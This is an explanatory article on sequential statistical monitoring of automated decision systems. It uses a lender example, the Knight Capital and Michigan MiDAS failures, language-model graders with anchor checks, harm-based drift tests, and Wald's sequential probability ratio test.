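# Sequential monitoring of high-volume automated decision systems

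## Why periodic audits miss fast failures

An automated decision system is software that makes individual decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit, warn a doctor about a patient or take down a post, with little or no human judgment in each. Its decision volume is the number of decisions it makes per unit of time. Organisations buy such systems largely for their volume, but high volume also makes a fault more harmful. A clerk who misreads a rule gets some cases wrong until a colleague notices, whereas the same error in a program affects every matching case, in every office, for as long as the program runs.

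Organisations check these systems through audits and monitors. In an audit, people review what the system has done. Audits take place on set dates, often once a quarter or once a year. A monitor runs alongside the system, tests data as they arrive and raises an alarm once the evidence of trouble is strong enough. This is called sequential monitoring when the test is statistical and each new batch of data updates its result. The line between audits and monitors is less clear than these definitions suggest. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a practitioner's question about the difference between them and lists how often to check as an open question.

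A system that worked well at launch can become less reliable because conditions change. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds, which can all occur at a lender. If the lender opens in a new region, different people apply (covariate shift). In a recession, a larger share of borrowers default, though the defaulters have much the same characteristics as before (label shift). If employers start hiring on short contracts, the same payslip may predict repayment less well than it used to (concept drift).

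Much drift is harmless. A harmful shift is drift that raises the rate of harmful decisions above what the organisation tolerates. It can develop over months, or a faulty software update can cause it between one decision and the next.

### The cost of finding out late

Excess harm is the number of harmful decisions that a system makes after a shift, beyond those that the normal rate would have produced. To a first approximation it is a product of three numbers:

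excess harm = decisions per day × rise in the harm rate × days until someone stops the system

Suppose a lender's system makes 100,000 decisions a day, and 1% of them are normally harmful, such as refusing an applicant who would have repaid or approving a loan the borrower cannot afford. The lender has decided to accept these 1,000 harmful decisions a day. If the share rises to 2%, the formula gives 100,000 × 0.01, or 1,000 extra harmful decisions for each day the shift lasts. The formula counts a refused car loan the same as a refused mortgage, and it assumes the rise is sudden and constant. For a gradual drift, the formula uses the average rise over the period instead.

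Suppose that auditors come every 90 days and recognise any shift on the day of the audit, and that the lender then switches the system off at once. If the shift is equally likely to begin on any day, it will have run for 45 days on average when the auditors arrive. At one decision per person, it will have harmed about 45,000 additional people. If the shift began just after the previous audit, the number is 90,000.

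Real auditors do worse because they usually draw their files from the whole period under review. If the shift began ten days before the audit, the quarter contains 80 days at 1% and 10 days at 2%, so the harmful share averages 1.1%. In a sample of 1,000 files, the auditors would expect 11 harmful decisions instead of 10. Chance alone moves that count by about three in either direction, so they would sign off. The shift would continue for another 90 days, until an audit of a quarter spent entirely at 2% found about 20 harmful files. By then the system would have made 100,000 extra harmful decisions, more than the supposed worst case.

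It helps to split the last factor in the formula, the time until someone stops the system, into its parts:

time to stop = waiting for data + waiting for a look + reaching the alarm threshold + responding

The lender first has to wait for data, because one extra harmful decision in a hundred can't be detected in the first fifty, and because it takes time to learn which decisions were harmful. The second wait is for the next look, when a person or program tests the accumulated data. Until then, any evidence already in the data goes unused. At the first look after a shift, the count of harmful decisions may be suspicious but still below the level at which the lender has agreed to act, so the third wait is for more evidence. The fourth comes after the alarm, while people read it, believe it, find the fault and switch something off. Each day spent in any of these four waits exposes the lender's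 applicants to another 1,000 harmful decisions.

With quarterly audits, the wait for the next audit far outweighs the other sources of harm. The average harm from that wait is proportional to the interval, so monthly audits would reduce the 45,000 to about 15,000. Regulators mostly let the organisation choose the interval. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the main US bank guidance of 2011, sets no interval for validating or monitoring a model. Frequency depends on the kind of model, the availability of new data and how much is at stake for the bank in the output, and a bank that ignores the guidance faces no supervisory criticism for that alone. Monitoring seems even sparser in medicine. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan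 for surveillance after deployment. They write that clinicians commonly check performance by hand and sporadically, and that patients may already have come to significant harm before anyone notices a decline.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a US stockbroker whose trading for itself and its customers made up roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its automated systems lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled the case. Knight consented to it without admitting or denying the findings.

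The system was an order router that split customers' orders, which the firm called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to trading venues. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg was designed to stop based on a count of how many shares of a parent order had already traded. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept this count and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and one of them missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did.

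The first sign that morning came at about 8:01, when an internal system began to send e-mails that named the router and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the cause.

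When trading began, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept sending child orders. The router turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders and more than 4 million executions, an average of nearly 1,500 unwanted trades a second. The trades covered 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. Knight bought about $3.5 billion more than it sold in 80 of the stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it bought in the other 74.

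Knight spent very little of the 45 minutes waiting for data. The SEC names one control that Knight lacked, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. At that rate of trading, the comparison would have shown an obvious mismatch within seconds. The account in which the stray positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but the monitoring tool they used generated no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high.

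Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so technicians tried to diagnose the router while it kept trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused orders arriving there to trigger Power Peg as well.

Knight reviewed its controls periodically, and the SEC's market access rule required a review at least once a year. Those reviews did not cover the possibility that the router might malfunction. Better ones could have helped, since the dormant code had been on the servers for nine years and an auditor might have questioned it. But an audit can only catch this kind of fault before it is triggered. Once the market had opened, even a daily review would have been no use. The firm paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), about what it had lost, on average, in just over a minute of trading.

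### Twenty-two months in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, did its damage far more slowly. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using it in October 2013 to identify benefit fraud and assess penalties. The federal district court opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (Eastern District of Michigan) describes the process. The program searched for discrepancies between employers' wage records and claimants' eligibility, and sent a questionnaire to the people it flagged. Those who did not answer in time (10 days online, 14 on paper) were found by default to have committed intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If people did not pay, it intercepted their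 tax refunds and garnished their wages.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off the automatic findings in August 2015. Its report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a total for the period of roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. The computer alone decided more than 20,000 of these, and staff played some part in the other 28,000. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of the staff-assisted cases and overturned 47.5% of them. Dale (2023), a later director of the agency, wrote that the system had a 93% error rate in its fraud findings. That figure presumably describes the fully automatic cases, since it cannot hold for all 50,000 if more than half of the re-examined staff-assisted ones survived review.

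Fifty thousand cases in 22 months is about 75 a day, far below Knight's volume, but data were not scarce here either. The agency generated twenty cases in less than half a day. With findings wrong about half the time, a random sample of that size would have contained nine or ten wrong ones.

Even frequent internal audits might not have caught these bad decisions, because audits are of little use when the standard they apply contains the error. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and so concluded that the person had worked in weeks when they had claimed benefits. This was agency practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an auditor who compared each case with the agency's rules would have passed it.

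Corrections in individual cases were also slow. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), learned in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It declared the original finding void on 30 September 2015, almost ten months after making it. An error measure based on reversed findings would therefore have been most of a year out of date.

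The one faster signal was the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge, which peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). This signal was ambiguous because the backlog had begun to grow in June 2013, before MiDAS went live. The state auditor's review, in which only 8% of appealed fraud findings survived, dates from February 2016, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The automatic findings had stopped six months earlier.

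The courts left some questions of blame unresolved. Bridge Michigan reported that the state spent $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action, but in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

### Speed against false alarms

Failures like these two call for a monitor that reacts quickly, but on the same data, a faster monitor raises more false alarms, meaning alarms that go off when no change of the monitored kind has happened. Statisticians measure how often false alarms occur by the average run length (ARL), the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Detection delay is the number of observations, or the time, between a change and the alarm. A good monitor has a long ARL and a short detection delay.

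*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the statistical theory, includes a small demonstration using random numbers whose average is zero. After the 500th number, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see in a plot. A running score of the evidence climbs after the change, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit. With the limit at 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. With the limit at 1, the monitor would react much sooner, but it has already raised a false alarm at observation 112, long before the change.

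Sixty observations take two months to collect if the data arrive daily, and one second if they arrive at 60 a second. High volume therefore shortens the wait for data, but not the wait until somebody looks at them or the time people need to respond. During both delays, harm accumulates in proportion to the volume.

The lender faces the same choice. Suppose its reviewers check 500 randomly chosen decisions every day and can tell at once which are harmful. They find an average of 5 harmful decisions a day at the normal rate of 1%, and 10 after the shift to 2%. Daily counts vary around these averages, so the lender has to choose the count at which to raise the alarm. The consequences of each choice can be calculated from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. The last column assumes that the lender stops the system as soon as the alarm sounds.

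| Alarm when the day's count reaches | Average time to a false alarm | Average detection delay | Extra harmful decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 days | 1.8 days | 1,800 |
| 12 | about 6 months | 3.3 days | 3,300 |
| 15 | about 13 years | 12 days | 12,000 |

With the limit at 10, the chance of a false alarm on any one day is only about 3%, but repeated daily testing produces about one a month. If a false alarm takes an analyst one morning to check, that rate is acceptable, and the first row looks best. If each alarm halts lending across the country, the lender may well prefer the third row and accept some 10,000 more harmful decisions when a real shift comes. Raising the limit from 10 to 12 looks worthwhile in most circumstances, because it adds only a day and a half to the detection delay and makes false alarms six times rarer.

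All three rows are much better than the perfect quarterly audit's 45,000, but they require 500 reviews a day, or 45,000 reviews a quarter. Checking more decisions would improve every row, as would adding up the evidence from one day to the next instead of starting afresh each morning. The lender would still have to choose a limit, whatever the method or the amount of data.

The example's least realistic assumption is that a reviewer knows the same day whether a decision was harmful. An approved borrower may take a year to default, and a refused applicant never gets the chance to show that he would have repaid.

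## What the monitor observes: outcomes, proxies and reviewed samples

A label is a finding that a particular decision was right or wrong, and label delay is the time between the decision and that finding. A proxy is a signal that arrives sooner and stands in for the label. The lender can choose among several signals, and those that show harm more directly usually take longer to arrive or cost more.

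### Confirmed outcomes

The most direct label for a loan is whether the borrower repaid. Lenders already record this, but it comes late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) compares the delay across fields. Card fraud takes days or weeks to confirm, because a customer has to notice the charge. Insurance claims take months to years, and clinical predictions can take years. If the lender's labels all took a year and its harm rate rose from 1% to 2% today, it would make 365,000 extra harmful decisions before the first label from the new period arrived. A missed first instalment is a useful proxy because it shows up within a month or two, but even a one-month delay means 30,000 extra harmful decisions.

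Waiting doesn't help with refusals, because the lender gets repayment labels only for people it approved. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose the lender approves 95,000 applicants a day and refuses 5,000. Its usual 1,000 harmful decisions a day are 600 loans that borrowers can't afford and 400 refusals of people who would have repaid. Then a fault makes the system refuse another 1,000 good applicants a day. The harm rate doubles to 2%, but the share of approved loans that are bad rises only from 0.63% (600 of 95,000) to 0.64% (600 of 94,000), a change that no monitor of repayments would detect. If the extra 1,000 harmful decisions had been bad approvals, that share would have risen to about 1.7%.

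The lender can get the missing labels by approving, at random, a few applicants whom the system would have refused. Approving one in fifty would add 100 loans a day. Normally 8 of those borrowers would repay, and after the fault about 23 would. That increase is easy to detect, but the lender has to make about 90 bad loans a day, partly at the borrowers' expense, and wait a year to see who repays. Content moderation also lacks labels, because nobody can observe the harm a removed post would have done. In a hospital, a doctor who acts on an alert changes the outcome that would have served as the label.

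### Appeals and complaints

Appeals fill part of this gap because they come from people the system refused, but they don't reveal wrongly approved loans, because nobody appeals an approval. Filing an appeal takes days or weeks, and a ruling can take months, as it did in Michigan. The lender has to handle appeals anyway, so the extra cost is small. A reversal is good evidence that one decision was wrong, but the number of reversals is much weaker evidence about the rate of wrong decisions, because it also depends on who appeals. If a clearer refusal letter raises the share of wrongly refused applicants who appeal from one in twenty to one in ten, appeals from this group double although the system hasn't changed.

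Informal complaints arrive faster but are messier. In 2025 they exposed a decline in the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude language models. Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), describes a bug that degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, with a growing effect from 29 August. Another bug affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 between 26 August and 5 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that there were three bugs in total and that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour.

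By late August, according to The Decoder, developers were sharing examples of poor output on Reddit, X and YouTube, and speculating that Anthropic was secretly throttling its models. Anthropic denied the throttling, but output quality had declined, and the company's own evaluations had missed it. One reason, according to a passage from Anthropic's postmortem quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result may therefore show little change. In its incident report, Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find and isolate the bugs.

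It happened again in April 2026. On 16 April, Anthropic introduced an instruction that limited the length of Claude's answers, after weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company found a 3% drop in quality when it ran broader tests during a later investigation, and that it withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Such evaluations typically use a fixed set of tasks, so they can miss a fault that affects other tasks or only some of the servers. Sampling the model's live output avoids this, but somebody then has to grade the sample.

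### Human reviewers and language-model graders

A reviewer can grade a decision on the day the system makes it. At ten minutes a file, the lender's 500 daily reviews take 83 hours, which is a day's work for about eleven full-time staff. The lender has to draw the files at random. If reviewers see only complaints, or only cases the system scored as doubtful, the share of harmful decisions they find is not a reliable guide to the share among all decisions.

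Random review is the most practical remedy for selective labels because it covers refusals as well as approvals. It is only a partial remedy, since a reviewer can judge whether the file supported a refusal but can't know whether the applicant would have repaid. Reviewers may also make the same error as the system, as Michigan's staff did when they averaged claimants' wages.

A language model can grade every decision within seconds. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a study of what happens when such graders change, gives prices of $0.000195 per call for a cheap model and $0.00156 for a strong one, for texts of about 600 tokens (words or parts of words). At those prices, the lender could grade its 100,000 daily decisions for $19.50 or $156. But the grades may be wrong, and a grader may make mistakes on the same cases as the system. Li simulated this by inserting answers that the strong model rated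 low and the cheap model rated high, all on one topic and one measure of quality. When the decline in quality was mild, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the strong model graded 30% of the answers.

### The system's own outputs and inputs

The lender can also track its approval rate, the spread of its credit scores and the number of decisions per minute. These figures are available immediately and cost almost nothing to collect. They work well for detecting gross malfunctions. Knight lacked a check of this kind, which would have compared outgoing with incoming orders. But these figures don't reveal errors that cancel out. If the system wrongly refuses 500 more applicants and wrongly approves 500 more, the approval rate stays at 95% while the harm rate doubles.

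Some methods get more information from the outputs by adding an assumption. If the system gives each of 100 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the lender can estimate two defaults without waiting for labels. This estimate is accurate only if the probabilities are. Solozobov points out that they become inaccurate when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and that the estimate then usually makes the system look better than it is. The method in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) also needs no true labels, but it assumes that the only drift is label shift, as in the recession example.

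The system's inputs are a popular signal but the least direct one. Banks commonly use the population stability index, which compares the current share of applicants in each band of a variable, such as income, with the share at launch. By convention, an index above 0.2 counts as a significant shift, but Solozobov calls such thresholds heuristics without known error rates.

Input drift can raise false alarms about harm, and it misses concept drift when the inputs themselves stay the same. Solozobov added artificial drift to a set of about 590,000 card transactions and monitored several proxies together. The proxies detected the drift every time the inputs changed, but failed to detect it when only the relation between inputs and fraud changed. Fraudsters exploit this by making their transactions look ordinary.

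Input drift also triggers alarms when nothing is wrong, and high volume makes this worse with a conventional significance test. If the share of applicants from one region rises from 10% one day to 10.4% the next, the difference is about three standard errors at the lender's volume of 100,000 applications a day. That is significant under most tests, but the cause is probably harmless, such as an advertisement in that region.

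### Testing for harm instead of change

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose to ignore the inputs and test the harm itself. The user picks a measure of loss, such as 1 for a harmful decision and 0 for any other. The average loss is the system's risk, which for the lender is simply its harm rate. The monitor raises an alarm when

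L > U + tolerance

where U is an upper confidence bound on the normal risk, from labelled data collected before deployment, and L is a lower confidence bound on the average risk since then. If U is 1.1% and the tolerance is 0.5 points, the lender gets an alarm once it can be confident that the harm rate exceeds 1.6%. The bound L holds at all times at once. The lender can therefore check it after every label, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level that it chose in advance.

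To show how this differs from a test for change, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10%. Several distortions were obvious to a person, but only shifting the digit within the frame, arguably the mildest to the eye, consistently harmed the classifier's accuracy. In a separate simulation, a general test for any departure from the original data behaved much the same under a slow drift that left accuracy nearly intact as under one that damaged it. They also warn that the evidence in such a test can shrink again over time, as the shifted data become the new baseline.

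Larger harms trigger the alarm sooner. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) show in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* that the expected delay of a related method depends inversely on the rise in risk.

The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas has two drawbacks for the lender. First, it needs labels, and although it accepts late ones, it can't raise an alarm before they arrive. Second, it averages over the whole period since deployment, so it can be slow to detect a change. If the system runs for a year at 1% and then jumps to 2%, the average since launch takes another full year to pass 1.5%. A monitor that keeps starting new tests avoids this delay.

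Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, keep the focus on harm but do without labels after deployment. They train a second model, an error estimator, to predict from the inputs where the first model will err. It doesn't have to predict the size of an error, only rank most of the bad cases above the good ones. On past labelled data they choose a cut-off above which the estimator flags a case, so that less than a fifth of the flags are mistaken. The monitor then counts flags and uses the inequality

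harmful share now ≥ flagged share now − mistakenly flagged share in the past data

The share of decisions that are harmful is at least the share that the estimator flags correctly. The method assumes that mistaken flags are no more common than they used to be. Suppose the estimator used to flag 0.75% of the lender's decisions, with 0.15% of all decisions flagged by mistake. If it now flags 1.75%, then under this assumption at least 1.75% − 0.15% = 1.6% of decisions are harmful, before allowing for sampling error.

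Amoukou and colleagues tested this on US census data by training a model to predict incomes in one state in 2014 and applying it to other states and later years. Their monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which averaged the predicted errors instead of applying a cut-off, detected 1%. Since the error estimator uses only inputs, it cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

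Even a real rise in harm need not mean that the system should go. In a recession defaults may rise under every possible lending rule, and the present rule may still be the best one. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, therefore test a different quantity:

gap = expected loss of the deployed decision − expected loss of the best available decision

with both losses under current conditions. An organisation rarely writes down how it weighs one kind of loss against another, so they infer the weights by assuming that the original decision was optimal when somebody made it. They use half of the new data to find the best alternative and the other half to measure the gap.

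Their real-world case is a plan that divided Atlanta's 78 police beats into six zones and stayed in force from December 2011 to March 2019. A general test for change exceeded its alarm limit at every check, while the gap test did not cross its limit until June 2016. The replacement plan reduced workload imbalance by 43%, so a better plan existed by 2019. It is harder to say whether June 2016 was the right time for an alarm, because the analysis is retrospective and the date depends on the tolerance the researchers chose.

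The gap test helps the lender decide whether to rebuild the system, but it can't replace a test of the harm rate. If a recession doubled the number of unaffordable loans under every available rule, the gap would stay at zero even though the loans would still hurt borrowers.

### Correcting many cheap scores with a few labels

The lender has 500 trustworthy reviews a day and could have 100,000 cheap grades of unknown quality. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. For one day's decisions, their estimate of the harm rate is

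R = (η/N) Σ pⱼ + (1/n) Σ hᵢ − (η/n) Σ pᵢ

The first sum covers the N decisions scored only by the grader, and the other two cover the n decisions that people have also reviewed. Each p is 1 if the grader flags the decision as harmful and 0 if not, and each h is the reviewer's verdict, coded the same way. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the grader.

Suppose η = 1 and the grader flags 2.5% of the day's unreviewed decisions. In the 500 reviewed files, people find 12 harmful decisions (2.4%) and the grader flags 15 (3.0%). The estimate is 2.5 + 2.4 − 3.0 = 1.9%. The grader's higher rate in the reviewed files suggests that the sample happened to contain more bad-looking files than the day as a whole, so the formula lowers the reviewers' 2.4%. A grader that flags far too many decisions does so in both groups, and the excess cancels on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased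 however poor the grader is, provided the lender sets η before seeing the day's data.

A poor grader does make the estimate noisier. The value of η that minimises the noise is

η = Cov(h, p) / [(1 + n/N) Var(p)]

which Zhang and colleagues estimate from recent data. It is near zero when the grader's flags are unrelated to the reviewers' verdicts, and the formula then reduces to the plain average of the reviews. Suppose the true harm rate is 2%, and the grader catches seven in eight harmful decisions but also wrongly flags 0.75% of all decisions. The 500 reviews alone have a standard error of 0.63 percentage points. With the best η, about 0.7, the error falls to 0.40 points, as if the lender had reviewed about 1,250 files.

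The alarm rule is the one that Podkopaev and Ramdas use, with these estimates in place of plain averages. In tests with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step, the gain in speed was modest. In an image task, the average risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined monitor raised its alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800, while a monitor without labels raised none. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the risk passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the combined and labels-only monitors raised their alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. With adaptive weights, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest grader and at step 450 with the strongest. Most of the tests allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is a generous limit.

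The correction requires the reviewed decisions to be a random sample of the stream that the grader scores. The lender's repayment records don't qualify, because they cover only approved applicants and describe last year's decisions.

### When the grader changes

An organisation that grades its decisions with a language model usually rents the model from another company, which may replace it or alter its instructions without notice. If the grades then fall, the organisation can't tell whether its decisions have become worse or the model has become stricter. Li distinguishes the two cases with anchors, which are items that people graded before monitoring began. The anchors and their human grades never change, so if the model starts to grade them differently, the model or its instructions must have changed.

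Li ran this on two collections of about 1,500 texts each, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. A cheap model graded every item, and a strong model graded 30% of them. At every fifth item, the strong model also regraded one of 200 human-graded anchors, drawn at random. The main monitor tested for falling quality in the stream, and the anchor monitor tested for a change in the gap between the strong model's grades and the human grades on the anchors. Both used e-processes, running measures of evidence that remain valid however often one looks, and each allowed at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The verdict is that the grader changed if the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the main monitor does (the guard window). If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor raises none by the end of that window, the verdict is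 that the system changed.

Li ran 60 streams of 1,200 items for each condition. Any change occurred at item 300. In each collection, when nothing changed, 2 of the 60 streams produced a false verdict against the grader and none did against the system. When the system became worse, the monitor correctly identified this in 41 of 60 streams of answers and 56 of 60 streams of summaries. Most of the other streams produced no alarm.

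Li then made two real changes to the grader. One was a new model version, which raised grades slightly, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors detected it in all 60 streams of answers, after a median of 498 items, and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries, after a median of 555. At the lender's volume, 498 decisions take about seven minutes. With 50 anchors and a regrade only every 20 items, detection fell to 7%. The change was not attributed to the system in any stream, partly because the main monitor reacts only to falling grades.

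The other change, an instruction to grade strictly, was a harder test because it did lower the grades in the stream. Li tested it in 120 streams of answers, half of which also contained a real decline in the system. With a guard window of 50 items, Li's rule attributed the change to the system in 29 streams, and with a window of 300 items, it did so in 10. For summaries, where the stricter grading had a larger effect, the number fell from 5 to none. The median delays were 370 and 205 items. The rule attributes the change to the grader even when the system has also changed, because Li considers the main alarm invalid once the grader has changed. A real decline can therefore stay hidden until somebody recalibrates the grader.

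The whole arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the strong model grade everything. Li notes that the anchors become outdated if the standard of quality changes, and that they are less likely to reveal a grader that has changed on only one topic.

Li compared the anchor monitor with two older methods on the same anchor grades. The rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry's default, compares the average of a recent window with the baseline and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. It repeats this with every new grade. The Page–Hinkley test is a classical change detector, whose alarm limit Li set with the help of 60 extra streams that contained no change. These are the results for chatbot answers:

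| Method | False alarms with no change | New version detected | Median delay | Strict grading detected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor e-process | 3% | 97% | 498 items | 97% | 370 items |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 130 items | 73% | 138 items |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 555 items | 65% | 530 items |

The 97% for the new version is 58 of 60 streams, presumably because the other two alarms came before the change. The z-test looks much faster than the other methods, but its alarm also came before the change in 16 of the 60 streams, which account for all of its misses. For summaries, it raised false alarms in 67% of the unchanged streams. Each stream contained about 240 anchor grades, so a test with a 5% chance of error had about 240 chances to raise a false alarm.

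## Testing a hypothesis as decisions arrive

A significance test, such as the rolling z-test in Li's experiment, starts from a null hypothesis, for example that the lender's harm rate is 1%. It raises an alarm if the data would be improbable under that hypothesis. Its 5% error rate holds only when the test is run once, on a sample whose size was set in advance.

### How repeated looks multiply false alarms

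When investigators compare two equally good treatments at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% with 10 equally spaced looks at the data, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000 (Pocock, 1978, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*). Simulations in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) gave almost the same figures: 5.1% for one look, 19.5% for 10 and 37.6% for 100. Ten tests on ten separate samples would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is lower for 10 looks at one growing sample because successive looks share most of their data and so tend to agree.

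On an endless stream of decisions, the chance of a false alarm reaches 100%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains this for web experiments that people watch continuously. The test divides the observed excess by its standard error. If the null hypothesis is true, this ratio keeps moving above and below zero however much data arrives, and eventually crosses any fixed limit. A lender that repeats the test every morning runs it 100 times in just over three months.

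Checking the data often is harmless if the alarm limit accounts for the repeated tests. Statisticians set such a limit in two main ways, one for testing after every observation and one for testing at a few planned times.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald published the first approach in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) decides between two exact hypotheses, such as the lender's harm rate being 1% or 2%. The lender chooses two error rates: α, the chance of an alarm if the rate is 1%, and β, the chance of missing a rate of 2%.

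After each reviewed decision, the lender updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are at 2% than at 1%. The ratio starts at 1. A harmful decision multiplies it by 0.02/0.01 = 2, and an acceptable one by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The test then has three possible outcomes:

- ratio ≥ (1 − β)/α: stop and conclude that the rate is 2%
- ratio ≤ β/(1 − α): stop and conclude that the rate is 1%
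- anything in between: review another decision

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the limits are 0.95/0.01 = 95 and 0.05/0.99 = 0.0505. A lender that has reached 500 reviews without stopping raises the alarm if it has found 14 or more harmful decisions, and accepts the 1% rate if it has found 2 or fewer. At 1,000 reviews, the counts are 21 or more and 10 or fewer.

The limits come from a short argument, which Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, sets out in full. Take every possible sequence of decisions that ends at the upper limit, B. Each is at least B times as probable at a 2% rate as at a 1% rate, so the same is true of all of them together. Their total probability is 1 − β at the 2% rate and α at the 1% rate. It follows that

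α ≤ (1 − β)/B

and the same reasoning for the lower limit, A, gives

β ≤ A(1 − α)

Wald treated both as equalities and solved them for A and B.

Wald's limits would give exactly the chosen error rates if the ratio always landed on a limit. But a harmful decision doubles the ratio, so it can overshoot the upper limit by jumping from 94 to 188, and the chosen rates aren't quite guaranteed. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, give the worst-case error rates as α/(1 − β) and β/(1 − α). For the lender, these are 1.05% and 5.05%, too small a difference to matter. An organisation that has to guarantee both error rates can set the limits at 1/α and β, here 100 and 0.05. The lender would then need only about a dozen extra reviews on average when the rate of harmful decisions is 2%.

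### How many decisions the test needs

The calculation is easier with logarithms, because each decision then changes a running sum. A harmful decision adds ln 2 = 0.6931 and an acceptable one subtracts 0.01015. The limits become ln 95 = 4.554 and ln 0.0505 = −2.986. The average number of reviews is the sum's average value when it reaches a limit, divided by its average change per review.

If the rate is 2%, the sum ends at the upper limit 95% of the time:

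average step = 0.02 × 0.6931 − 0.98 × 0.01015 = 0.00391

average distance = 0.95 × 4.554 − 0.05 × 2.986 = 4.177

reviews needed = 4.177 / 0.00391 ≈ 1,070

If the rate is 1%, it ends at the lower limit 99% of the time:

average step = 0.01 × 0.6931 − 0.99 × 0.01015 = −0.00312

average distance = 0.01 × 4.554 − 0.99 × 2.986 = −2.911

reviews needed = 2.911 / 0.00312 ≈ 930

A test on a sample of fixed size, with the same two error rates, needs

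n = [(2.326 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / 0.01]² ≈ 2,130

where 2.326 and 1.645 are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds 1% and 5% of the time.

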